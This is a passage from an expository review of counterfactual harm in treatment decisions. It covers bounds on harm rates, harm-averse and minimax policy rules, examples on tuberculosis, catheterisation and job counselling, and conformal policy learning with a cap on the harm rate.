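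The rejoinder makes the stronger argument. The records can't change the average effect on all men, but they can reveal the effects within two groups of men. Mueller and Pearl used that information in their own analysis but left it out of the one they criticised. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove a result that holds beyond this example. If analysts can properly combine the two kinds of data, the data imply some counterfactual harm if and only if the treatment is harmful on average among either the people who would choose it or those who would decline it.

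The proof relies on what we can infer about a group when all we know is its survival rates with and without treatment. If survival is lower with treatment, some people must be worse off. If it is the same or higher, the treatment may have harmed no one. So the data can prove counterfactual harm only where the ordinary conditional effect is already negative.

However, the proof is about detecting harm, not deciding what to do. Suppose patients arrive unconscious and nobody can ask what they want. The average effect on men is still +28 points, so an interventionist would give the drug to all of them. Mueller and Pearl calculate that 21% of men would die with the drug but live without it, so someone averse to harm might refuse to give it. The two sides would then disagree about the decision even though they accept the same data.

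### Combining a trial with records

Both analyses of the drug depend on combining trial data with patient records, which Dawid and Senn doubt is safe. People in the trial must resemble those in the records, both in how they respond to the drug and in which treatment they would choose. Patients in the records must also have received the treatment they wanted. Trials often fail the first condition because they exclude very sick patients or recruit at unusual hospitals.

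The accuracy of the estimate of harm depends on how closely the men in the trial match those in the records. Suppose the men in the trial were sicker, so that only 60% would have survived if they had chosen for themselves. The drug would then harm at least 60 − 49 = 11% of them, not 21%. If 49% or fewer would have survived, the argument would provide no evidence of harm.

The figures in the example are also extreme. Sarvet and Stensrud note that the men are "exceptionally adept" at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. Dawid and Senn prove that combined data can give an exact harm rate only if, among people who would choose the drug, at least one option leads to certain survival or certain death, and the same is true among people who would decline it. When the data are less extreme, the records can still raise the smallest possible harm rate, but they don't give an exact one.

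Asking patients may work less well once the results are known. Men in the records presumably declined the drug for a reason connected with its danger to them, such as a bad reaction to a similar medicine. If doctors announce that men who want the drug should have it, some men who would previously have declined it will want it, and men's answers would no longer reveal who is at risk.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

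Sawant and Stensrud have a different objection to counterfactual harm, which applies even if we know exactly how many people gain and lose. They imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that may later become active and kill. They score the six possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
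| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |
| *Average score* | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the scores are utilities, all three options are equally good on average. Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever, compared with the current one, it leaves at least as many people better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for the half of patients they cure, and for anyone who gets resistant tuberculosis instead of dying. Trials can't show how many people are in the second group, so the share who benefit could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3.

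| New treatment | Replaces | Share better off | If outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics | no treatment | 50% to 67% | 58% |
| Weak antibiotics | strong antibiotics | 50% to 67% | 58% |
| Weak antibiotics | no treatment | 17% to 33% | 31% |

Doctors would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics after one trial, and then to weak antibiotics after another. Each change is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. By their rule, the doctors should then stop treating people, and could repeat the sequence.

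This can't happen with a yes/no outcome such as survival, because the share helped minus the share harmed equals the difference between two survival rates. If strong antibiotics have a higher survival rate than no treatment, and weak antibiotics have a higher rate than strong ones, then weak antibiotics must also have a higher rate than no treatment.

With more levels, a tiny improvement counts the same as an enormous one, and this breaks the link to the average. Three levels are enough. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and drugs A, B and C give them these results:

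| Type of patient | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | fair | bad |
| 2 | bad | good | fair |
| 3 | fair | bad | good |

Drug A is better than B for two-thirds of patients, B is better than C for two-thirds, and C is better than A for two-thirds. Yet each drug gives a third of patients a good result, a third a fair one and a third a bad one. An interventionist would say the three drugs are equally good.

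The interventionist's ranking is never circular, because each option has one expected utility, but someone still has to choose the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud show that if both kinds of cure are much better than any form of tuberculosis, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment last. If latent tuberculosis is nearly as good as a cure, and resistance to strong antibiotics nearly as bad as death, the order reverses. They also show that giving harm more weight can prevent a circular ranking. Anyone who thinks that making one patient worse off outweighs making two better off would never switch to strong antibiotics.

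### Scoring all the options together

Koch and colleagues reply that the circle results from comparing the treatments two at a time. They recommend giving each option a single score that accounts for what would happen under all the others. They prove that such scores satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the decision-maker's preferences are about all of a patient's potential outcomes, not only the one that occurs.

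This removes the circle, but a preference between two options can then depend on which others are under consideration, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a planner scores each of the three tuberculosis options by how many of the other two it is expected to beat. If the outcomes are independent, giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so giving no treatment is best. But if weak antibiotics run out and the planner takes them off the list, strong antibiotics become the better option, scoring 0.58 to 0.42. It would be strange to tell a patient to take strong antibiotics only because the pharmacy has no weak ones, when she wouldn't have wanted the weak ones anyway.

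### Weighing the size of harm

Richens and colleagues' penalty avoids both problems. It depends on how much worse off people are, not just how many. It also compares every option with the same default, so each option has a single score that doesn't change when another option (apart from the default) is added or removed. Here are the scores for the three tuberculosis treatments at λ = 1, with the numbers from 1 to 6 as utilities and independent outcomes.

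| Default action | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 3.50 | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2.67 | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| Weak antibiotics | 2.81 | 2.67 | 3.50 |

No row contains a cycle, and none would even if the default changed each time doctors adopted a new treatment. A harm-averse planner switches only if the gain in average utility is greater than λ times the expected harm. Every switch therefore raises the average, so a series of switches can't lead back to the start.

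The planner also wouldn't accept two switches in turn but reject the same change made in one step. No one can lose more in going from A to C than the sum of their losses in going from A to B and from B to C, so if both smaller steps pass the test, the direct one does too. Sawant and Stensrud's example is therefore a good argument against counting winners and losers two treatments at a time, but not against a penalty for the size of harm.

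The table does support the complaint about defaults, however. The three treatments have the same average, so the harm-averse rule always ranks the default first, because the default can't be worse than itself. If two clinics applied this rule to the same patients, one that began with strong antibiotics would keep prescribing them, and one that began with no treatment would go on treating nobody.

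## Can data show how many people a treatment harms?

Even if doctors agreed on a default action and on how much extra weight harm deserves, they would still need to know how many people a treatment harms to apply a harm-averse rule. Some researchers think data can often narrow the range of possible numbers enough to make a decision. Others doubt that a true number always exists.

Kallus proves that even unlimited data can determine the exact harm rate only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options always leads to the same outcome. For example, if everyone in a group dies without treatment, treatment can't make any of them worse off. Such certainty is rare, and without it the data can only narrow the harm rate to a range, which statisticians call partial identification.

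### The range of possible harm rates

Among people with characteristics x, let μ(x,0) be the share who survive without treatment and μ(x,1) the share who survive with it. Anyone the treatment harms would survive without it and die with it, so the share harmed can't be larger than the smaller of μ(x,0) and 1 − μ(x,1).

The floor comes from τ(x), which equals the share helped minus the share harmed. If τ(x) is −5 points, the treatment must harm at least 5% of the group, and more if it also helps anyone. If τ(x) is zero or positive, the treatment may harm nobody. Averaging over all groups gives Kallus's bounds:

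E[max(0, −τ(X))] ≤ harm rate ≤ E[min(μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1))]

Kallus proves that every value in this range is compatible with the data, so no analysis of the same data can narrow the range without adding an assumption.

In Richens and colleagues' example, either treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, which is consistent with harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of people. Treatment 1 actually harms 0% and treatment 2 harms 10%. Both rates fall within that range, so the treatments can't be distinguished using survival data.

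More detailed records can help. Suppose that doctors can divide the patients into two equal halves with very different prospects:

| Patients | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Lowest possible harm rate | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, undivided | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| First half | 90% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Second half | 10% | 65% | 0% | 10% |

The ceiling for the whole population is now the average of 5% and 10%, which is 7.5%.

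This can settle a decision even though the harm rate is still unknown. A harm-averse planner treats if B − (1 + λ)·H is positive, where B is the share helped and H the share harmed. Since B is the average effect plus H, the condition simplifies to

average effect > λ·H

Treatment is therefore sure to pass the test if λ is below the average effect divided by the highest possible harm rate. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, use this ratio to show that a decision may not require an exact harm rate. In the example, dividing the patients raises the ratio from 30/20 = 1.5 to 30/7.5 = 4. A planner who counts harm four times as much as benefit (λ = 3) could not be sure about the treatment before the division, but can now approve it for the whole population. The treatment would still be in doubt for the first half of the patients alone, because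 their average gain of 5 points and harm ceiling of 5% give a ratio of only 1.

Not every characteristic that predicts survival lowers the ceiling. Suppose that treatment raises survival from 60% to 90% in one half of the patients and from 40% to 70% in the other. The ceilings are 10% and 30%, which average 20%, the same as before. The average doesn't change because the ceiling in each half is the share of treated patients who die, and these shares average to the share who die overall. In the earlier split, the second half had a lower ceiling because so few of its patients would have survived untreated.

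The ideal characteristic would show who recovers without treatment. Suppose a test could identify these robust patients in Richens and colleagues' example. The other patients would die untreated, so neither treatment can harm them. All the robust patients would survive on treatment 1, giving a harm rate of exactly zero, while a fifth of them would die on treatment 2, giving a rate of exactly 10%. A trial that included this test could therefore distinguish the two treatments.

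In a simulation by Kallus, half of the people do well under each of two options, so the average outcome is the same. When the recorded characteristics predict nothing, the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. As they become more predictive, the range narrows towards a single value of 25%.

### Proof of harm in career counselling

The lower bound on the share of people harmed is above zero only if treatment is harmful on average in some group, and the CATE-maximising rule doesn't treat such groups. Data can therefore prove that treating everyone would harm some people, but not that the CATE-maximising rule harms anyone, as long as the default is no treatment and the analyst uses the same characteristics as the rule. Data also rarely rule out harm from the rule. In the example with two unequal halves, the rule treats everybody and may harm up to 7.5% of them.

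Kallus looks for provable harm in a large French experiment, published by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand in 2014. It compared standard services for unemployed people with counselling by a public agency and with counselling by private firms. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a government might make the change, especially if it saved money.

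The lowest possible harm rate was zero before Kallus accounted for personal characteristics. Including those recorded before the experiment raised it above zero for three changes: from standard services to public counselling, from standard services to private counselling, and from private to public counselling. The confidence intervals for these lower bounds also excluded zero. Kallus concludes that each change must leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found. However, he calls the characteristics "somewhat uninformative", and the result is better evidence that harm occurred than of how common it was.

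Kallus's method chooses the groups with one part of the data and measures their losses in another, to guard against finding groups that only look worse off by chance, as happened with the aspirin trials. In a trial with known treatment probabilities, a poor model of τ(x) tends to understate the floor, because it includes people who gain or leaves out people who lose, which makes the measured loss smaller. Sampling error remains, but the method doesn't need an accurate prediction for each person.

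The proof does assume that counselling one job-seeker has no effect on another, which Crépon's experiment on job placement gives reason to doubt.

### Assumptions about how the two outcomes are related

Analysts can narrow the range by making an assumption about how each person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it. The strongest common assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the treatment makes nobody worse off. The harm rate is then zero, and the CATE is the share of people helped. This assumption may be reasonable when a treatment has no known way of causing the bad outcome.

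Data can refute monotonicity by revealing a group with a negative average effect, but they can't confirm it, as treatments 1 and 2 show.

A more flexible approach is to assume a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far the people who would do best without treatment are also those who would do best with it. For a yes/no outcome, this is the same as the ordinary correlation, ρ, and within any group it determines the harm rate:

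harm rate = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ·√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)·μ₁(1 − μ₁))

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the survival rates without and with treatment. When they are 50% and 80%, the formula reduces to 10% − 20%·ρ.

| Assumed correlation | Harm rate | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (treatment 1) | 0% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 35% |
| 0 (treatment 2) | 10% | 40% |
| −0.5 | 20% | 50% |

Correlations outside this range are impossible with these survival rates. Every correlation within it produces the same trial results, so no trial of this kind can show which is right.

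An analyst might assume only that the correlation isn't negative, since people in good general health often do better with or without treatment. That would halve the ceiling, from 20% to 10%. But the correlation could be negative if a drug provokes a fatal reaction mainly in people with strong immune systems, who are also the most likely to fight off the disease unaided. The share of people harmed could then be higher than 10%.

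Giving the same person both options at different times can provide some evidence. For example, a patient with frequent headaches could try a drug one week and a placebo the next. Gelman and Mikhaeil note that this requires repeated measurements and strong assumptions about how the first treatment affects later results. The method doesn't work when the outcome is death.

### Outcomes with many levels

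The range is often wider when outcomes have more than two levels. Suppose ten patients could walk 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 kilometres without a drug. With it, the distances would be 2 to 11 kilometres. A perfect trial would reveal both lists but not which distances belonged to the same patient.

The same lists could result if everyone walks one kilometre further, or if the eight fittest patients each lose a kilometre and the other two improve from 1 and 2 kilometres to 10 and 11. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%. If the trial recorded only whether patients could walk at least 6 kilometres, the success rate would rise from 50% to 60%, and the maximum possible harm rate would be 40%. The maximum is higher when the trial records distance because even a small loss counts as harm.

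Kallus extends his bounds to such outcomes by comparing the two distributions at every possible cut-off. For the ceiling, the calculation is

1 + the smallest value of [P(Y(1) < y) − P(Y(0) ≤ y)]

In the walking example, the smallest value occurs at y = 2. Nobody walks less than 2 kilometres with the drug, while 20% walk 2 kilometres or less without it, which gives 1 + (0 − 0.2) = 80%. When analysts have data on patients' characteristics, they do this calculation separately for each kind of patient and average the results.

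The rank correlation between the two distances doesn't determine how many patients the drug harms. The correlation is zero if the distances are independent, which leaves 36% of patients worse off, and almost zero (0.03) in the arrangement that harms 80%. To determine the share harmed, the analyst would have to assume the whole pattern of pairs.

Limited data widen the range further. *Uniform inference for value functions* (2019) applies bounds of this kind to the effect of job training on earnings. It reports that the effect differs greatly across the earnings distribution, but that the confidence bands for the bounds are wide in places.

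With graded outcomes, the size of the losses may also matter more than the number of people who lose. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) therefore studies the average effect on the worst-affected share of people, such as the bottom tenth. Nobody can identify these people, but on average they must do at least as badly as the tenth with the lowest CATEs. The CATEs alone set no limit on how much worse they might do. In another analysis of French job-search counselling, Kallus finds that a change with a small average benefit has a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

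### Which counterfactual objectives data can support

Some objectives depend on what would have happened but don't require knowing how the two outcomes are paired. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) identifies exactly which objectives these are, in a proof that Koch and colleagues cite. The loss in that paper is a score to minimise, and it may depend on all of a person's potential outcomes.

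Under the usual assumptions for estimating treatment effects, data can always determine the difference in average loss between two policies if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome, plus an optional term that can combine several potential outcomes but doesn't depend on the decision. The optional term cancels when policies are compared.

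Harm-penalised utility fails this test. If 1 stands for survival and 0 for death, the treatment harms a person when

Y(0)·(1 − Y(1)) = Y(0) − Y(0)·Y(1)

equals 1. The product Y(0)·Y(1) identifies people who would survive either way, whom a trial can't count. The same product appears in the expression for being helped, Y(1) − Y(0)·Y(1). If harm and benefit have equal weight, subtracting one from the other removes the product and leaves Y(1) − Y(0), whose average a trial can estimate. Any extra weight on harm leaves some of the product behind. The planner's harm aversion is therefore exactly what makes the objective impossible to calculate from survival rates.

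Other kinds of regret are easier to handle. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release a defendant, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial, and they assume that detention prevents crime. Suppose 80% of defendants would commit no crime if released. A judge who detained everyone would jail that 80% unnecessarily. The judge can include a penalty for detaining such people, because the penalty depends only on what would happen after release.

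But suppose the judge releases everyone and wants to know how many of those who offend would have obeyed the law under supervision. The answer depends on how the same person would behave under each of the two options, and it could be anywhere from 10% to 20% of all defendants. A penalty for these cases would therefore make the average loss impossible to calculate.

The penalty for needless detention also shows that counterfactual objectives can add something useful when there are more than two options. An ordinary loss depends only on what happens after the judge's decision. Because no detained defendant commits a crime, it can't distinguish defendants who needed to be in jail from those who didn't. Koch and Imai prove that no ordinary loss would rank the judge's policies the same way as a loss with this penalty in every population.

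Under monotonicity, data are enough to evaluate any counterfactual objective with a yes/no outcome. When the only choices are treatment and no treatment, monotonicity means that nobody is in the harmed group, so the two survival rates determine how many people are in each of the other three.

Koch and Imai treat each person's potential outcomes as fixed. On that view, the harm rate has a true value, even if no trial could reveal it.

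### Russian roulette and genetic luck

In Kallus's simulation, the harm rate usually has no true value, because he specified how likely each simulated person was to do well under each option but not how their two outcomes were related. Gelman and Mikhaeil doubt that real patients always have a fixed outcome under each option, and argue that assuming they do can lead to absurd decisions.

They imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette. The existing game kills one player in six and the new one kills one in seven. Obviously, anyone forced to play should prefer the new one. If the two results are independent, however, 42 typical players divide into four types:

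| Result in the existing game | Result in the new game | Players out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30 |
| dies | lives | 6 |
| lives | dies | 5 |
| dies | dies | 1 |

Changing games helps six players and harms five. A planner who counts harm twice as much as benefit gets a score of 6 − 2 × 5 = −4 and keeps the deadlier game. Any λ above 0.2 leads to the same decision.

Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by describing each player's potential outcome as a probability of survival instead of as life or death. Switching to the safer game raises every player's probability from 5/6 to 6/7. Nobody's prospects get worse, so a harm-averse planner chooses that game. The planner still gives harm extra weight, but only after averaging over the spin of the cylinder.

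They contrast this with two antidotes to a deadly snakebite. The existing antidote fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the one-seventh who have another, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as before, but now five people in 42 would die because of the switch, given their genes. A harm-averse planner may therefore keep the old antidote, even though more people die with it.

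A trial could not reveal the difference between the case of the two antidotes and that of the two games, because the survival rates are identical. But a genetic test could identify the people the new antidote would harm, while there is no fact about whom the new game would harm.

Many real treatments probably fall between these extremes. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a headache drug that never works for migraines but sometimes works for other headaches. The type of headache is a fixed difference between patients, while whether the drug works for a non-migraine headache may be partly due to chance. They suggest averaging over the chance within each type but giving extra weight to losses for patients of a type that the treatment makes worse off.

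They also admit that the distinction isn't purely physical. Suppose a company can choose between losing all customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by six and losing all those whose numbers are divisible by seven. The number determines who leaves, just as the gene determines who dies. But the company might reasonably treat the departures as random, because nothing else distinguishes these customers. So how to count harm depends partly on the reason for giving it extra weight.

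An interventionist would choose both the new game and the new antidote, because a bitten patient who doesn't know her genes has the same chances as the player.

Gelman and Mikhaeil define harm more sensibly, but their approach doesn't make it easier to measure. They say a treatment harms people if it lowers their own probability of survival. This resembles Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist harm, except that it takes account of every relevant trait, including those doctors can't record. If a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, the harmed people's losses in survival probability, averaged over the whole population, could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points, because a trial can't show how much of the variation between patients is chance.

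### Harm that comes from chance

Watson and Beckers also allow for chance but count its effects as harm. In their nondeterministic causal models, a patient may have only a probability of survival even after every hidden cause is known. Call this probability b with treatment and c without it. Given those causes, their model treats the two outcomes as independent, so the probability that the treatment harms the patient is

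c·(1 − b)

In Russian roulette, this is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, but there is no harm under Gelman and Mikhaeil's approach. So accepting that outcomes are partly random doesn't settle whether the harm rate has a true value, or what that value is.

The formula can give odd results. If patients have an even chance of surviving a disease and a pill has no effect on that chance, the formula implies that the pill harms 25% of patients and helps another 25%. Watson and Beckers acknowledge that a treatment can have a positive harm rate even if it improves everyone's chances. They suggest using a lower λ to allow for this, perhaps taking the harm rate of an ineffective treatment as a benchmark. But that benchmark depends on how much of survival is due to chance.

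Without further assumptions, these models give the same range of possible harm rates as models with fixed outcomes. Their advantage is that they permit new assumptions, such as that no hidden cause makes survival or death certain, so that every patient's probability of survival stays at least some minimum distance from 0 and 1.

Watson and Beckers test this on a model fitted to data on 48,842 people. In the model, education affects income and age affects both, but they hide age from the analysis. When they assume the correct minimum distance, about 0.12, the range for the share of people who benefit shrinks from 16.1 percentage points to 3.0. The range for the share harmed shrinks equally, because the two shares differ by the average effect, which is known. Watson and Beckers call this result optimistic because the model records only whether people are over or under 45. More detailed hidden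 causes would push some probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Assuming too large a distance can produce a range that excludes the true share.

Another option is stochastic monotonicity, the assumption that treatment doesn't lower anyone's probability of survival. This is weaker than ordinary monotonicity, which rules out any possibility that a patient would die with treatment and live without it. A drug that raises a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 60% satisfies stochastic monotonicity even if that possibility remains.

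To show what this can achieve, Watson and Beckers take the trial results for men from Mueller and Pearl's drug example, in which 49% recovered with the drug and 21% without it, but imagine less extreme patient records. In these records, 70 of every 100 patients choose the drug, and 28 of those 70 recover. The other 30 decline it, and 14 of them recover.

Combining the records with the trial, as Mueller and Pearl did, gives each group's recovery rate under the option it did not choose. Among patients who chose the drug, 40% recover with it and 10% without it. Among those who declined it, 70% recover with it and 47% without it.

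| Evidence and assumption | Possible harm rate | Highest λ at which treatment is sure to pass | Decision at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0% to 21% | 1.33 | undecided |
| Trial and records | 0% to 16% | 1.75 | undecided |
| Trial, records and stochastic monotonicity | 0% to 11.5% | 2.44 | treat |
| Trial, records and ordinary monotonicity | 0% | no limit | treat |

Stochastic monotonicity is enough to determine the decision at λ = 2, but not the harm rate. Sometimes the decision can be made without that assumption. Dawid and Senn invented a data set to show that the harm rate can remain unknown even after researchers combine a trial with records. Watson and Beckers calculate that, for these data, treatment would still be sure to pass for any λ below 2.33, including the value of 2 that Dawid and Senn used.

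This is a good answer to the claim that an uncertain harm rate makes harm aversion useless, but a weaker one to someone who suspects that a treatment is dangerous, because stochastic monotonicity assumes that the treatment lowers nobody's chance of a good outcome. The data can contradict that assumption only if the treatment is harmful on average among people who would choose it or among people who would decline it.

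Treatment 2 shows that Watson and Beckers' formula can put the ceiling on harm below the true rate. Suppose the treatment raises survival from 50% to 80% both in patients who choose it and in those who decline it. The data are then compatible with stochastic monotonicity, and the formula lowers the ceiling from 20% to about 14%. But if everyone allergic to the treatment would have recovered without it, the true harm rate is 20%.

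## How much benefit is lost when harm is limited?

No policy based on the same characteristics can have a better average outcome than the CATE-maximising rule. Limiting harm therefore reduces the average benefit whenever it changes who gets treatment, unless the average effect in the affected groups is zero. Sarvet and Stensrud object that if the outcome is survival, this means extra deaths. Supporters of harm-averse rules can answer that giving up a little benefit may prevent a lot of harm. Richens and colleagues' lower dose of aripiprazole is a weak example of this because the harm it avoided was tiny.

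A trial can estimate how much a limit on harm reduces the benefit, but it usually can't show how much harm the limit prevents. Studies of harm-averse policies therefore have to weigh a measurable loss of benefit against a possible reduction in harm.

### Separate weights for harming and failing to save

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, use two weights. The first, u_g, is the value of saving a patient who would die without treatment. The second, u_l, is the cost of killing a patient who would have lived. Every treatment also has a cost, c. Compared with leaving a patient untreated, treatment is then worth:

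| | Lives if untreated | Dies if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives if treated** | −c | u_g − c |
| **Dies if treated** | −u_l − c | −c |

Nobody knows which cell a patient belongs in, so the planner averages over people with the same characteristics x. If treatment harms a share g(x) of them, it helps a share τ(x) + g(x), and the average gain from treating them is

u_g·(τ(x) + g(x)) − u_l·g(x) − c = u_g·τ(x) + (u_g − u_l)·g(x) − c

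If the two weights are equal, the middle term vanishes and the planner no longer needs to know g(x). The planner then follows the CATE-maximising rule and treats when u_g·τ(x) exceeds the cost. If u_l is larger than u_g, the average benefit has to be higher to make up for the people whom treatment harms. If u_l is smaller, the planner may treat people for whom treatment is worse on average, because it might save some of them.

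When treatment costs nothing, this is the same as Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm, with λ = u_l/u_g − 1.

### What counts as the worst case

Since the data give only a range for g(x), Ben-Michael and colleagues use minimax rules. They compare each policy with an alternative, find the harm rate in the range that makes the policy look worst, and choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. The policy they choose therefore depends on which alternative they use for the comparison.

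Suppose a free treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, which means it harms between 0% and 20% of patients. If the alternative is to treat nobody, the planner assumes the worst case, in which the treatment harms 20%. If the alternative is to treat everybody, the worst case is withholding a treatment that harms no one, so a harm-averse planner assumes 0% and follows the CATE-maximising rule.

The planner can also judge a policy by how far it could fall short of the best choice for someone who knew the true harm rate. Treating could fall short by up to 20λ − 30 points, and not treating by up to 30. The planner treats if the first figure is no larger than the second, which gives the same decision as assuming a harm rate of 10%, the middle of the range.

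| Alternative | Harm rate the planner assumes | Treats if λ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 20% | 1.5 |
| Best choice if the harm rate were known | 10% | 3 |
| Treat everybody | 0% | no limit |

Two planners with the same data and the same λ of 2 can therefore make opposite decisions. The more cautious one may also give up a large benefit without preventing any harm. If the drug is treatment 1 from Richens and colleagues' example, it harms nobody, but a planner who compares it with treating nobody would withhold it, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

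More data don't solve this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues simulated samples of 100 to 10,000 people and compared their policies with the best possible one. The gap kept shrinking as the samples grew when the weights were equal, but stopped shrinking after a certain point when they differed.

### Heart catheters in intensive care

Ben-Michael and colleagues apply these rules to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. The procedure is a diagnostic test that can lead to life-saving treatment, but it carries risks. The data come from a controversial 1996 study by Connors and colleagues of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure.

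The outcome is survival for 30 days. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that catheterisation raised the death rate by 4.5 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.2. Doctors chose who had the procedure, so this estimate is right only if the records contain everything relevant to their choices.

The simplest policies use a patient's predicted chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has an order not to resuscitate. With equal weights, the policy gives catheters to patients who have no such order and a predicted chance of survival below 50%. The estimated effect was also positive for patients without an order and with a predicted chance above 80%, but a policy with a single cut-off can't treat both groups.

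Ben-Michael and colleagues then fixed u_g at 1 and varied u_l from 0.5 to 2. At 0.5, with treating everybody as the alternative, the policy assigned catheters to almost all patients without an order and most of those with one, although the procedure was harmful on average. As u_l rose, the researchers switched the alternative to treating nobody, and the policy assigned catheters to fewer patients and eventually to none. Policies that used the best possible choice as the alternative changed less. At 0.5, these policies still withheld catheters from patients with an order, and at 2 they assigned them to some patients with a poor chance of survival.

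More detailed policies used decision trees based on ten clinical characteristics. For each one, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the largest shares of patients it could be harming or failing to save.

| Policy | Could harm up to | Could fail to save up to |
|---|---|---|
| Treat almost nobody | almost none | 25% |
| Equal weights | 6% | just over 18% |
| Treat almost everybody | 30% | almost none |

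Treating almost everybody led to the most deaths and using equal weights led to the fewest, but equal weights were only slightly better than treating nobody. Both columns reach their highest values in the same worst case, so we can subtract one change from the other. Per hundred patients, treating nobody fails to save nearly seven more than equal weights does but harms six fewer, so it leads to about one more death at most.

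On these rounded figures, a planner who believed the worst case would stop using catheters altogether if they considered a death caused by the procedure even 1.2 times as bad as a death it could have prevented. A planner who believed the procedure harmed hardly any of the selected patients would keep using it. A small extra weight on harm can change the decision here because the average benefit is small.

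### A cap on the harm rate

Planners who don't want to choose a weight can limit the harm rate, just as they can limit adverse events. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a policy that minimises the number of people it fails to save while harming no more than a fixed share. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) maximise the average outcome under a similar cap, α, and require the policy to stay within it even if the harm rate is the highest value consistent with the data.

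Let γ(x) be the highest possible harm rate among people with characteristics x. The best policy treats the groups with the highest ratio of benefit to possible harm, τ(x)/γ(x), and stops when the possible harm reaches α. It never treats a group with negative τ(x).

In the earlier example, treatment raises survival from 90% to 95% in one half of the patients and from 10% to 65% in the other. It could harm up to 5% of the first half and up to 10% of the second.

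| Cap on the harm rate | Who gets treatment | Average gain in survival |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% or more | everyone | 30 points |
| 5% | patients with poor prospects | 27.5 points |
| 2.5% | a random half of the patients with poor prospects | 13.75 points |

Lowering the cap from 7.5% to 5% reduces survival by only 2.5 points, because it excludes only patients who gain little compared with the harm they might suffer. Lowering it again, from 5% to 2.5%, reduces survival by another 13.75 points. How much benefit is lost therefore depends heavily on where the cap is set, even for a single treatment.

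An earlier method by Li and colleagues (2023) also caps the harm rate, but according to Jin and Egami, it assumes that a person's outcomes with and without treatment are not negatively correlated. This assumption can halve the highest possible harm rate, in which case the same cap lets twice as many people get the treatment. If the assumption is wrong, the policy can harm more people than the cap allows, and a trial might never reveal it.

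### How conformal policy learning works

Conformal methods compare a new case with past cases to guarantee a limit on the error rate. Jin and Egami adapt them to treatment decisions, where an error means treating someone whom the treatment harms. Their method requires a yes/no outcome. In a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss, it has five steps.

1. Use part of the data to fit models that predict each person's chance of a good outcome with and without treatment. From these, estimate the ratio of benefit to possible harm, τ(x)/γ(x).
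2. For each kind of person in the rest of the data, keep only the treated participants or only the untreated ones. Keep the treated if a bad outcome with treatment seems less likely than a good outcome without it, and otherwise keep the untreated.
3. Flag everyone who might be a victim of harm. These are the treated participants who had a bad outcome and the untreated ones who had a good outcome.
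4. When a new person arrives, count the flagged participants whose ratio is at least as high as the new person's. Add one, and divide by one more than the number of participants kept in step 2.
5. Treat the new person if the result is no larger than α and the predicted effect is positive.

With a cap of 2.5% and 1,000 participants kept in step 2, a new person can get treatment only if no more than 24 flagged participants have a ratio at least as high.

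The flags stand in for harm, which nobody can observe. Someone harmed by treatment would have a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it, so step 3 flags them whether or not they were treated. It also flags many people whom treatment doesn't harm, such as a treated patient who would have died anyway. The flagged share therefore overstates the harmed share, so a policy that keeps the flagged share below α also keeps the harmed share below α. Step 2 reduces the overstatement by using whichever group should contain fewer flags.

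The method guarantees that the chance of harming a new person is at most α. With a cap of 2.5%, the policy should harm at most 25 of the next 1,000 people on average. This holds for any sample size and even if the models in step 1 are poor, though poor models will make the policy less beneficial. The guarantee assumes that the new people come from the same population as the trial participants and that treating one person doesn't affect another.

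The guarantee holds on average over all the trials that researchers might have run, so a policy learned from an unlucky sample can exceed the cap. The cap, α, is also a share of everyone rather than of those treated, so a policy that treated 5% of people and harmed half of them would meet a cap of 2.5%.

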